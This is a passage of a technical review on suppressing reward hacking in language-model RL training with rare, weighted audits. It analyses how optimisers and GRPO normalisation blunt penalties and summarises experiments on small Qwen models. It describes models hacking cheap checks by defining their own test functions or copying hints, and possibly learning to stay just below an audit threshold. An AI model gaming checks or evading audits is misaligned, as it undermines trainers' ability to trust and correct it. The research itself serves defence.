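| Adam, β₂ = 0.99 | 7.96 | 10.24 | 2.3 wrong |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 4.46 | 19.8 | 15 wrong |

The movements are given in multiples of the step size. With a short memory, the large gradient raises v when it arrives, which shrinks its own step. By the time most of the small gradients arrive, v has fallen again, so their steps are larger.

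A weight above 1/p can reverse the drift, because a larger gradient keeps v high for longer, which shrinks the small steps that follow. At β₂ = 0.95, a gradient of about 480 instead of 101 would be enough. If the audit came only once every 201 steps, the gradient would have to be about 6,600. Halving the audit frequency therefore multiplies the necessary penalty by 14, whereas Becker's argument would only double it. The larger weight also nearly freezes the parameter between audits, which blocks useful learning as well as hacking.

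Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. The divisor therefore never falls between large gradients, and in their simulation the parameter reached the correct end. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found and repaired a mistake in the proof that AMSGrad converges. AMSGrad has a drawback for heavily weighted audits, because one extreme gradient permanently shrinks that parameter's later steps. Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used.

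They also show that Adam can fail without rare or extreme gradients. For any fixed β₁ and β₂, a repeating cycle of one gradient slightly above 2 and two of −1 can make it move in the wrong direction. The same holds for several related optimisers, including AdamW and Muon. For Adam itself, it also holds when the gradients come in random order. In all these examples, the average gradient favours the correct direction by only a small margin.

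Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* why Adam works well in practice despite such examples. Each example is a problem built to make Adam fail at values of β₁ and β₂ chosen beforehand, whereas a trainer starts with a problem and can tune β₁ and β₂ to it. They prove that Adam converges if β₁ is less than √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem. If different batches favour different parameter values, Adam only gets close to a solution, but it gets closer as β₂ approaches 1.

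The threshold rises as batches get smaller. Zhang and colleagues reproduce results for a model with 1.2 billion parameters in which the best β₂ was 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more and 0.999 for batches of 64 or 128. Rare audits probably need a higher β₂ too, because they also make informative gradients scarce. In the table, the drift went in the right direction only when β₂ rose from 0.999 to 0.9999, which gave v a memory of 10,000 steps, about 100 times the gap between large gradients.

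### Group normalisation in GRPO

GRPO samples a group of K outputs for each prompt and compares their scores with one another. The advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ,

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the group's mean score and σ is the group's standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to σ.

In a group of two, the higher score always gets an advantage of +0.71 and the lower one −0.71, however far apart they are. If one output is a hack and the other is an ordinary failure, the hack gets +0.71 when it escapes the audit and −0.71 when it is caught. Training therefore discourages the hack on average only if the audit probability is above one half, whatever the size of the penalty.

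Li and colleagues prove a similar limit for larger groups. If one output receives a very low score R, it dominates both the mean and the standard deviation. Its distance from the mean is about |R|(K − 1)/K and σ is about |R|/√K, so R cancels out and the advantage approaches

−(K − 1)/√K.

No output's advantage can ever be lower than this. Every other output's advantage approaches +1/√K, including those of the uncaught hacks.

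In their arithmetic task, a group of eight might contain four hacks that score 1.2 and four failures that score 0.2. Without an audit, each hack has an advantage of +0.94. The table shows the effect of an audit that catches one of the hacks and lowers its score. The last column is the overall push on hacks, which is the sum of the four hacks' advantages divided by eight.

| Score of the caught hack | Its advantage | Each uncaught hack | Each failure | Overall push on hacks |
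|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.77 | +1.06 | −0.35 | +0.18 |
| −5.94 | −2.42 | +0.59 | +0.17 | −0.08 |
| −100 | −2.47 | +0.37 | +0.34 | −0.17 |

The middle row shows the score under inverse-probability weighting (IPW) at an audit probability of 28%. That score already brings the caught hack's advantage within 3% of the limit of −2.475, so even a score of −100 would barely lower the advantage.

The number of caught hacks varies from zero to four. With independent audits at a 28% rate, there is a 27% chance of catching none, in which case training reinforces all four hacks. The average push on hacks is +0.016 under IPW, compared with −0.468 under a full audit and +0.468 with no audit. So IPW removes nearly all the encouragement to hack in this group, but provides none of the discouragement it should.

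Rarer audits make this worse, and a larger penalty does not fix it. Li and colleagues prove that the average push approaches its unaudited value as p approaches zero, whatever penalty the trainer uses. For this group, their bound implies that the average push stays positive unless the audits have at least an even chance of catching one of the four hacks, which requires an audit probability of about 16% or more.

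### Removing the standard deviation

The simplest remedy is to stop dividing by σ, so that the advantage is rᵢ − r̄. IPW and a full audit then give the same average push in the example, −0.25. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) introduced this version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, to address a different problem.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that dividing by σ gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. If seven of eight outputs pass and one fails, σ is small, and the failure gets an advantage of −2.47. If four pass and four fail, each failure gets only −0.94, although an evenly split group is more informative about what the model has yet to learn. With scores of 1 and 0 and no division, the two advantages are −0.875 and −0.5. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a very small σ can also make the gradients unstable.

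Dr. GRPO also changes how training averages over the length of an answer. The original method spreads a wrong answer's penalty over all its words, so the longer the answer, the weaker the penalty on each word. Liu and colleagues warn that this may make incorrect answers progressively longer.

Removing the division may help even without audits. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that models trained on a similar arithmetic task generally performed worse at the end of training with the division than without it. In Li and colleagues' training runs, IPW also suppressed hacking much better without the division.

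A trainer who wants to keep dividing by σ can apply the weight afterwards. Li and colleagues describe a correction that computes a group's normalised advantages with and without a full audit. If the trainer audits the group, the correction multiplies the difference by 1/p and adds it to the unaudited advantages. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. In the example, each hack keeps its +0.94 when the group goes unaudited and gets −5.75 when the trainer audits it, far below the usual limit. The average is −0.94, as under a full audit. Like removing σ, this correction preserves the average by letting the full noise through.

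### Weights that fade during training

The effect of a weight can also gradually disappear when a large network trains repeatedly on the same examples. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested weights from 1:256 to 256:1 on several kinds of network and task. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

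A large weight can have little effect if the network is large enough to get every training example right. Weights matter when the network has to get some examples wrong, because they determine which ones it should get wrong.

A standard classifier shows how the effect fades. Let the margin s measure how strongly the network favours the correct label for an example with weight w. The example's pull on the network is

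w/(1 + e^s) ≈ e^−(s − ln w)

when s is large. A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 100, or 4.6. This matters a great deal when margins are around 2. But the classifier can keep reducing its loss by increasing all its margins, and a difference of 4.6 means little once they reach 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of this process.

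Their work and later research qualify the result. Real training stops after a finite number of steps, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights can then still affect how well a network handles new data. The effect depends partly on how the weights change the margins. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so restrains the margins, restores some of the weights' influence, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not. The strength of the L2 regularisation a trainer chooses therefore partly determines how much a weight of 100 counts.

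For audits, the weight's effect is most likely to fade when a trainer collects a fixed set of outputs and trains a reward model on it many times. Suppose the set contains 50 similar hacks and an audit catches one. The audit labels that one "bad" with a weight of 50, while the routine check has labelled the other 49 "good". A network that memorises all 50 labels learns only that one output is bad, and the weight no longer makes up for the 49 wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new outputs, so it has less opportunity to memorise old ones. Li and colleagues used each batch for only one or two parameter updates.

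### How closely these limits resemble limited wealth

Clipping resembles limited wealth most closely, because it caps the average correction at pc, just as limited wealth caps the expected fine at pW. Group normalisation also requires a minimum audit probability and reproduces Stigler's problem with small and large offences. In the group of eight, a trainer who gives a destructive hack a score of −100 and a harmless one −5.94 discourages the destructive hack only about 2% more strongly.

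However, a large penalty for one hack in GRPO can leave the uncaught hacks in its group with a positive advantage, whereas a thief's lack of money does not protect other thieves. Clipping can also remove most of the influence that innocent outputs have on a training step. If a batch's gradient contains a correction of 50 and, for other parameters, a useful push of 0.6, clipping at a threshold of 1 divides the whole gradient by about 50 and reduces the useful push to 0.012.

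Unlike a court, the trainer can also raise the limit, by choosing a higher c or β₂ or by removing σ. But a limit may keep training stable. In the earlier example of overshooting, a correction with a weight of 100 turned an error of 1 into −9. With a clipping threshold of 1, the same correction would reduce the error to 0.9. An audit with no extra weight would have had the same result, so clipping prevents the overshoot here by cancelling the entire weight.

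## What happened when rare, heavy audits were used to train language models?

Calculations for a single training step suggest that heavy weights add noise and that optimisers weaken them, but cannot show how much this matters over a whole run. In September and October 2026, three groups of researchers published training experiments with partial audits. All the language models they trained with audits were small, open Qwen models.

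| Study | Parameters | Length of a run | Outputs per run | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 steps | 307,200 | 2%, 5% or 20% of all outputs |
| Li and colleagues | 3 and 4 billion | 40 steps | 10,240 | usually 28% or 33% of passing outputs |
| Moya and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 20 steps | 320 | 25%, 50% or 100% of passing outputs |

Only Wang and colleagues audited as few as one output in fifty, and only they varied the audit probability while keeping the expected fine constant. Most of the other runs audited at least a quarter of the outputs that passed the cheap check, so their audits were not especially rare.

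### Three audit rates with one expected fine

Wang and colleagues trained their model to answer general questions and requests. The routine check was a reward model the same size as the model being trained, and it picked the better of two answers about 80% of the time. For an audit, they averaged the scores of two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Audits therefore gave a better estimate of quality, but they could still be wrong.

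They measured both scores in standard deviations. An output that escaped the audit received its cheap score, C. An audited output received

A − F × max(0, C − A − τ),

where A is the accurate score, F is the fine and τ is the tolerance. A tenth of the starting model's outputs exceeded the tolerance. Suppose that τ is 0.5 and that an answer has a cheap score of 2 and an accurate score of 1, so it exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. If an audit catches it, its score falls to −1.5 with a fine of 5 and to −24 with a fine of 50.

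After 600 training steps, two judge models from another family compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's. The table gives the trained model's win rate, averaged over two or three runs. The last column gives the share of the gain in the cheap score that the accurate score did not match. It is negative when the accurate score rose more than the cheap one.

| Audits | p | F | Win rate | Unmatched share of gain |
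|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.666 | 41% |
| Rare, severe fine | 0.02 | 50 | 0.672 | 20% |
| Intermediate | 0.05 | 20 | 0.709 | 21% |
| Frequent, mild fine | 0.2 | 5 | 0.714 | 11% |
| Audits without a fine | 0.05 | 0 | 0.680 | 37% |
| Every output, no fine | 1 | 0 | 0.757 | −26% |

The rare, severe audits barely improved on no audits. Across the three settings with fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in p, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand that an interval above zero would count as evidence for frequent audits, and that an interval entirely between −0.03 and 0.03 would fit Becker's argument. Most of the increase came from raising p from 0.02 to 0.05, which added 0.037 to the win rate, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 added only 0.005.

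Noise probably explains part of the result. Each step used 512 outputs. With a tenth of them above the tolerance, an audit probability of 0.2 leads to about ten fines per step, and a probability of 0.02 leads to about one, with none in about a third of steps. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at p = 0.02, −7.5 at p = 0.2 and −1.3 without audits. Wang and colleagues did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so there was no limit on their size like the one in GRPO. They conclude that a few fined outputs dominated each update.

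The rare fines reduced exploitation of the less accurate check, halving the share of its gain that the accurate score did not match, from 41% to 20%. More frequent audits (p = 0.05) with the same expected fine reduced exploitation about as much, which is consistent with Becker's argument. The judges still preferred the answers from p = 0.05, possibly because the noisier updates from rarer audits discouraged exploitation but taught the model less about writing good answers. The unmatched share is not independent of training, because audits reward the accurate score directly.

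### What else changed with the audit rate

The expected fine was the same in all three settings, but the total expected penalty was not. Suppose that the model's answer already exceeds the tolerance, and that the model adds one more unit to the cheap score without improving the answer. It gains one unit if the answer escapes the audit. An audit takes that unit away and also imposes the fine, so the expected loss is

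p(1 + F),

which is the formula for a tax evader who has to pay the tax plus a surcharge. With the three fines, the expected loss is 1.02 at p = 0.02, 1.05 at p = 0.05 and 1.20 at p = 0.2. Since the gain is 1, exploiting the cheap check further costs the model 0.02 on average in the first case and 0.20 in the last. A risk-neutral offender would therefore have ten times as much to lose under the frequent audits. Some of their advantage may come from this difference rather than from less noise.

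More frequent audits also give training more accurate scores, which help the model even without penalties. Wang and colleagues measured this benefit separately by running audits that replaced the original score but imposed no penalty. At p = 0.05, these audits raised the win rate by 0.014, whereas audits with penalties raised it by 0.043. They infer that deterrence accounts for most of the effect.

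That control was run at only one audit probability. At p = 1, accurate scores without fines raised the win rate by 0.091. If this benefit rises linearly between p = 0.05 and p = 1, it is about 0.026 at p = 0.2, roughly half of the 0.048 gain from frequent audits with fines. If it instead rises by the same amount each time p doubles, it is about 0.050, which would explain the whole gain. A run at p = 0.2 without fines would have shown how much of the gain came from accurate scores alone.

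The comparison between p = 0.02 and p = 0.05 is more convincing. If the benefit of accurate scores shrinks in proportion to p, it accounts for only about 0.008 of the 0.037 difference. The expected losses, 1.02 and 1.05, are also nearly equal. However, each setting had only three runs, and the runs at p = 0.05 varied more than the others.

The full runs also tested only one expected fine. Wang and colleagues first tried expected fines of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 in pilot runs of 150 steps. The two smaller fines closed about a fifth of the gap in exploitation between no audits and full auditing. The largest closed 44%, so they used it in the full runs.

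### The score for a caught hack

Li and colleagues studied hacks that an audit could identify with certainty. In their arithmetic task, taken from *Countdown-Code* (2026), a short program can determine whether an expression is correct. In their programming task, which uses problems from LeetCode, an audit runs each problem's real tests. In both tasks, hacks made up about a quarter of the outputs at the start.

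Scoring a caught hack as an ordinary failure, the obvious choice, can leave an audited group with no effect on training. Suppose a group contains four hacks and four failures, and the trainer audits every hack. All eight outputs then get the same score, so every advantage is zero. Training still reinforces hacks in unaudited groups.

Li and colleagues instead use what they call a reflected penalty, which puts a caught hack as far below a failure as a pass is above it. If a pass scores a and a failure scores b, a caught hack scores

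b − (a − b) = 2b − a.

This value is −0.8 in the arithmetic task and −2.5 in the programming task. In the group of eight, the advantage changes from +0.94 to −0.94 for each hack and from −0.94 to +0.94 for each failure.

The choice of penalty matters even if the trainer audits every passing output. In three runs on the programming task where the trainer scored caught hacks as failures, hacks still made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of outputs in the last ten steps. The reflected penalty removed them in all three runs.

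With partial audits, the reflected penalty alone is too small. If all of a group's passing outputs are hacks and the trainer audits the whole group with probability p, the push towards hacking is reversed with probability p and unchanged otherwise. Its average is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

times its original size, so training discourages hacking only if p is above one half. The reflected penalty thus works like a surcharge equal to the tax, which required the authority to audit half of all returns. A trainer who audits only a third of the passing outputs needs either a larger penalty or a better way of choosing what to audit.

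### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

GRPO rewards a hack more strongly if few other outputs in its group pass. In a group of K outputs with k passes, each pass has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

With 16 outputs per group, a hack gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only output that passes, 0.97 if it is one of eight that pass, and zero if all 16 pass. An audit takes the same effort in each case but prevents much more reinforcement when the hack is the only output that passes.

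Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they use up the budget, which is a fixed share of the passing outputs in the batch. If the next group is too large for the remaining budget, they audit it with a probability that keeps the average number of audits on budget. They prove that this order minimises the average push towards hacking among designs that audit whole groups, select them only by number of passes and give every caught hack the same score. The proof assumes that an audit is worth no more in groups with many passes than in groups with few.

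On the programming task, with a budget of one third, the choice of groups determined the outcome. The table shows the share of hacks in the last ten steps.

| Audited passing outputs | Score of a caught hack | Hacks in steps 31–40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| Random single outputs | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| Random groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |

In the first five steps, 55–63% of audits caught a hack when they targeted the groups with the fewest passes, compared with 44–46% when groups were chosen at random. As hacking declined, fewer outputs passed, so the audit budget shrank too. A run that targeted the groups with the fewest passes used about 1,350 audits, roughly half as many as a run that chose groups at random.

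The difference carried over to new problems, where models trained with random-group audits hacked 49–62% of the time and the others at most 0.3%. Accuracy hardly differed, partly because a program can solve the problem correctly and still contain the hack. Late in training with random-group audits, 84–95% of outputs, including nearly all the correct ones, defined their own test function.

Choosing the right groups does not help if the penalty is too mild. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and scored caught hacks as ordinary failures, hacks still made up 46% of outputs at the end. Auditing eight random groups and scoring hacks the same way left 42%. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes and applying the reflected penalty reduced hacks to 0.04%. Each figure comes from a single run.

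### Random audits with a weight of 1/p

A trainer can also make random audits work by increasing the penalty. Li and colleagues tested two ways to do this on the arithmetic task at p = 0.28. Inverse-probability weighting lowered the score of each caught hack to −5.94. They ran this version without dividing by the standard deviation, because the division would have cancelled most of the weight. In a single run that kept the division, hacks still made up 19% of outputs at the end.

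They took the second method, the group-level correction, from a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. This is the correction described earlier, which keeps the division but applies the weight afterwards. Suppose that a full audit would change an output's advantage from A⁰ to A¹, and that the trainer audits the group with probability q. The corrected advantage then has a variance of

((1 − q)/q) × (A¹ − A⁰)².

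For a hack in the group of four hacks and four failures, the standard deviation is 3.0 at q = 0.28.

Both weighted methods suppressed hacking, but models trained with them answered fewer new problems correctly than models trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes. The table gives the difference in accuracy for each run, in percentage points.

| Method | Hacks in steps 31–40 | Accuracy compared with fewest passes first |
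|---|---|---|
| Random groups, no extra weight | 50% | −5.3 |
| Random single outputs, weight 1/p | under 1% | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 |
| Random groups, group-level correction | 0.4–2.2% | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 |
| Group-level correction, more audits where few outputs pass | 0.3% | −1.2 |
| Every passing output | under 2% | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 |

In the second and third runs, accuracy was about 52% when the trainer audited the groups with the fewest passes, compared with about 41% and 45% under inverse-probability weighting. In the first run, the weighted audits removed nearly all hacks but replaced them with failures. The model was therefore no more accurate than one trained with unweighted random audits, even though half of that model's outputs had become hacks.

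Some of the failures were unfinished answers. Under inverse-probability weighting, 3–14% of answers reached the length limit, compared with at most 1.6% when the trainer audited the groups with the fewest passes. Doubling the limit made only 9 of 1,779 cut-off answers correct, so the limit did not cause the difference. A gap of 4.5 to 5.9 points remained among answers that the grader could read.

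The last row of the table helps explain the loss. The group-level correction has the same average update as a full audit of the same batch, yet the full audit stayed within about two points of the best partial method. The loss therefore comes from the randomness of the audits and how the trainer distributes them, rather than from the average update. The run that gave groups with few passes a higher chance of an audit recovered most of the lost accuracy, which supports this explanation. Its training used about 1,500 audits, but Li and colleagues had first checked another 5,250 outputs to choose the probabilities.

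This comparison is less direct for inverse-probability weighting, because it imitates a full audit without dividing by the standard deviation, but this difference is unlikely to explain the loss. When neither method divided by the standard deviation, auditing the groups with the fewest passes was 14.0 and 9.4 points more accurate than inverse-probability weighting in the two runs that allow a comparison.

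Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the randomness causes the damage. The optimiser may contribute. They clipped gradients to a maximum length of 1 and used AdamW, so two updates with the same average gradient could still move the parameters by different amounts on average.

### A heavier penalty when audits become rarer

Li and colleagues also cut the audit budget on the programming task. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes still worked when the budget was 20% of passing outputs, with less than 0.3% hacks at the end of training. At 10% it failed in both runs, which ended with 40% and 45% hacks. By Becker's argument, a larger penalty could make up for the missing audits, and Li and colleagues tried this in several ways at the 10% budget.

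| Change at a 10% budget | Hacks in steps 31–40 |
|---|---|
| None (a caught hack scores −2.5) | 40% and 45% |
| A caught hack scores −11.5 | 7.9% |
| Audits change advantages 3.1 times as much | 0.04% |
| Random groups with the group-level correction | 0.8% |

The score of −11.5 reduced hacking only temporarily. Hacks fell to 2% of outputs around steps 16–20, then rose to 10% by steps 36–40. When Li and colleagues continued training with a fresh optimiser, hacks reached 45% within ten steps.

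Normalisation explains why a lower score added so little. If a group contains only hacks and failures, and every hack is audited, any audit score below a failure's score produces the same advantages. Scores of −2.5 and −11.5 therefore have different effects only in groups that also contain correct or malformed outputs. At the larger budget of one third, even a mild score of −0.25 suppressed hacking in the one run that tested it. The two successful methods apply their weight after normalisation, so it reaches the update in full. Each was run only once at this budget.

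A very low score can still be useful if audits are spread over many groups. In another pair of experiments, with p = 0.4 and a score of −11.5, auditing random single outputs lowered the hack rate by 39 and 32 percentage points compared with auditing random whole groups. An extreme score shrinks the advantages of uncaught hacks in the same group, and auditing single outputs spreads this effect to more groups. The hack rate was still 13.7% in one of the two runs.

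A calculation on the starting model predicted most of these outcomes. Li and colleagues added up the average advantages that each method would give to that model's hacks. They expected hacking to disappear if the sum was negative and to persist if it was positive. This was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had predicted in advance. But the calculation did not predict the return of hacking after the score of −11.5. It predicted less than 10% hacks for the continued run, where the actual share in the last ten steps was 40.5%.

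A more negative sum does not guarantee better training, either. A method that audited parts of groups made the sum more negative, but it left hacks at 48% in a run where auditing whole groups with the fewest passes left them at 31%. One difference is that with partial audits, chance determines which of several similar hacks is penalized, which adds noise. The average push is a good guide to whether a method can work, but not to how well. All of these runs lasted only 40 steps, which is too short to show whether other successful methods would fail later.

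### Correcting the gradient instead of the score

Moya and colleagues left the scores unchanged and corrected the gradient. In their task, the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule. The routine check covers only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Each prompt also contains a hint that is wrong except for its last pair, so the model can pass by copying it. The starting model was correct 30.5% of the time and hacked the check 39.1% of the time. After 20 steps of ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of its answers passed but only 2.2% were correct.

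Their method estimates two directions from each batch. The direction g makes passing outputs more probable, and h makes hacks more probable. Only audited hacks contribute to h, each with a weight of 1/p. The method then removes the part of h that lies along g:

v = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g.

The correction moves the parameters against v, in addition to the ordinary training step. If the correction is small enough, it does not change the share of outputs that pass. Every passing output is either correct or a hack, so if hacks become rarer, correct outputs become more common.

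The table gives the final share of correct answers, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the result of moving against h itself, without removing anything.

| Audit probability | Correct with the projected correction | Correct without the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 0.25 | 95.2% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of the passing outputs reduced audits from about 293 to 72 per run and lowered accuracy by only two points. The projection did not improve the final result, but it made learning faster. After five steps with full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct with the projection and 65.6% without it.

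These runs used few audits but did not test heavy weights. Moya and colleagues rescaled every correction to the length of the ordinary optimiser step, or to a small minimum if that step was shorter. Multiplying h by four therefore changes neither the direction nor the length of the correction, so the weight of 1/p cancels out. A batch with one caught hack moves the parameters as far as a batch with ten. The rescaling prevents the huge updates that a large weight can cause, but the size of the correction is no longer unbiased.

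The task probably helped as well. Copying the hint is the main way to hack it, so a correction based on one caught hack should also discourage most others. The starting model could already solve the task, so training only had to make it do so more often.

When Li and colleagues tried the original method on their arithmetic task, it ruined the model in a single step. They were training all 3 billion parameters, whereas Moya and colleagues had trained only a small set of added ones. A version adapted to account for AdamW's scaling avoided the collapse, but 65% of outputs were hacks at the end, compared with 15% without the projection. Both versions let caught hacks keep their good scores, so every ordinary training step still reinforces hacking and the correction has to outweigh it. Li and colleagues note that the original guarantees do not cover their adaptation. They ran each version only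 once.

### Why the studies disagree about targeting

Wang and colleagues conclude that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones, but in experiments by Li and colleagues, random audits mostly failed unless they carried extra weight. The size of the penalty explains much of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues raised the fine to 1/p, where p is the probability of an audit, so it kept its full average effect when audits were rare. On the programming task, Li and colleagues gave random audits the penalty they would have used for a full audit, so a one-in-three chance of an audit provided only about a third of the correction. When they used a weight of 1/p, random audits suppressed hacking too.

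The rules for choosing which outputs to audit also differed. Wang and colleagues' reward model gave continuous scores, so there were no passes to count. They audited an output if their reward model rated it much higher than a second reward model from another family did. They set the threshold to select 5% of the starting model's outputs, but the share rose to 8.2% as the two reward models disagreed more during training. Li and colleagues' rule required fewer audits as training went on because fewer outputs passed.

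The claim that targeted and random audits are equally efficient also rests on a single comparison, with random audits at p = 0.05, the most efficient of the three random settings. Targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.0026 per thousand audits. Random audits raised it by 0.0028 at p = 0.05, but by only about 0.0010 at p = 0.02 and 0.0008 at p = 0.2. Targeted audits also reached a win rate of 0.731, the highest of any partial method, while random audits at p = 0.2 used 2.4 times as many audits to reach 0.714.

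Better targeting could reduce the number of audits further. Li and colleagues tested a rule that used advance knowledge of which outputs were hacks, and it matched their usual results with 648 audits instead of 1,403. A real trainer does not have this information, but a good predictor of hacks might achieve part of the reduction.

A model may also learn to avoid audits when the rule that triggers them is predictable. Under targeted audits, Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more outputs just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the difference may be due to chance. The overall audit rate went up, so if the model did learn to stay below the threshold, it did so only for outputs close to it.

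## Can the noise be cut without more audits?

In Li and colleagues' experiments, weighted random audits removed most of the hacks but also lowered accuracy, apparently because of the audits' randomness rather than their average effect. A trainer can reduce this randomness in several ways without running more audits. Some keep the average gradient correct, while others give up part of the correction to reduce noise.

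| Method | Average gradient | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Weight only the difference between the two checks | Right | Several |
| Audit some outputs more often, then reweight | Right | One run by Li and colleagues |
| Cap the weights | Too small a correction | Only for related weights |
| Divide by the total weight | Slightly off with few audits | None of weights alone |
| Replace one large step with many small ones | Too small a correction | None, only linear models |
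| Train a reward model on the audits | Off wherever the model is wrong | Widely used |

### Weighting only the disagreement

Let g be the gradient that an output would contribute if the trainer audited it, and let c be the gradient from its cheap score. Instead of counting an unaudited output as zero, the trainer can use c. For an audited output, the trainer uses

c + (g − c)/p.

The average is c + p × (g − c)/p = g, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the cheap check is. The audits add noise only where the two checks disagree. For one output, the added variance is

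(g − c)² × (1/p − 1).

Statisticians call a score used this way a control variate. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 outputs and ten audits per step, with a mean gradient of 0.1 and a second moment of 1.

| Average of (g − c)² | Noise | Signal ÷ noise | Steps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 41% |
| 1 (the same as using no cheap check) | 0.32 | 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 33% |
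| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 1% |

If the quick check removes 90% of the squared gradient, ten audits with it give the same noise level as about 92 without it.

That requires a very accurate cheap check. Suppose both checks give verdicts of +1 or −1. Every wrong verdict then has a squared disagreement of 4, so an average of 0.1 means the cheap check is wrong only 2.5% of the time. A cheap check that is wrong 25% of the time saves no audits, and one that is wrong more often adds noise. Farahi and Vashistha found a similar limit in a simulation. Their correction had less variance than the audited data alone when measurement errors were moderate, but more once the errors were about as large as the natural spread of the data.

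A trainer can limit the damage by multiplying c by a constant λ wherever it appears. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) shows that such an estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and derives the value with the least variance. If every output has the same audit probability, this value is

λ = E[gc] / E[c²].

For verdicts of +1 or −1, the best λ equals one minus twice the error rate. Wang and colleagues' reward model picked the better of two answers about 80% of the time. With an error rate of 20%, the best λ is 0.6, and the reward model would save only about a third of the audits. The trainer should estimate λ from earlier batches, because a λ that depends on the current audits can bias the estimate.

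The inverse-probability weighting in the arithmetic experiments already worked this way. An audit changed a program's score only if it found a hack, so audits of correct programs added no noise. The noise came from the hacks, and a control variate can't remove it unless the routine check gets better at detecting them.

### Corrected labels in training from human feedback

Statisticians call the same formula "doubly robust" because it gives the right average if either the audit probabilities or the cheap scores are right. A trainer who chooses the audits at random knows their probabilities, so the average is right even if the cheap scores are wrong. Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, applies the idea to a small set of human labels and a large set of machine labels. It starts with the average human label, then adds λ times the amount by which the average machine label on the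 large set exceeds the average machine label on the small set.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers labelled with the better one. An AI labels every pair and people label some of them. The training loss is the loss on the AI's labels, minus an estimate of how much the AI's errors changed it. In the paper's bound on the final error, the part due to the human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is how often the AI disagrees with people. If the AI disagrees with people on 10% of pairs, this part is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and no AI.

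To test the method, they reversed 40% of the labels at random and then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. For the last row of the table, a small AI model supplied the noisy labels instead, and a larger model supplied the labels that would otherwise come from people. The two models agreed 62% of the time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won, against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers otherwise.

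| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Corrected | All labels true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 84 | 93 | 96 |
| Summaries | 65 | 79 | 80 |
| Dialogue | 55 | 67 | 68 |
| Dialogue, with a weaker AI's labels | 72 | 79 | 84 |

The trained models were small, with 125 million parameters for the reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. The correction clearly beats mixing good and bad labels, but the comparison did not include a model trained only on the human-labelled fifth. With an error rate of 40%, the average squared disagreement is 1.6, so at the start of training the corrected gradient should be noisier than a gradient from the human labels alone. The gain therefore probably came from removing the AI's errors rather than from reducing noise.

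Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did include that comparison in *ABC-Align*. They used DPO to train a model with 3 billion parameters, with human labels for 5% of the pairs and AI labels that were wrong 10% of the time. On new pairs, the model ranked the better answer higher 64% of the time when trained on human labels alone, 67% when trained on all the labels pooled, and 69% with an unbiased correction. This result agrees with the calculation that a cheap check can save audits at this error rate.

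However, they also prove that even unlimited AI labels cannot remove all the noise from an unbiased correction of this kind. Its variance is always at least S/n, where S is the part of the human gradient's variance that cannot be predicted from the AI's gradient. This limit assumes that people label a random sample in which every pair is equally likely to be chosen. A biased correction can have a lower variance.

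They also used the correction with GRPO, which required them to normalise the scores from each check separately before combining the gradients. If a trainer mixes the scores first, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the average. The group-level correction that Li and colleagues tested also avoids this problem because it applies its weight after normalisation.

### Auditing some outputs more often

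So far, every output has had the same chance of an audit. Suppose instead that output i has an audit probability of pᵢ and a weight of 1/pᵢ, and that dᵢ is the typical size of the disagreement between the checks for outputs like it (the square root of the average squared disagreement). For a fixed number of audits, the variance is lowest when

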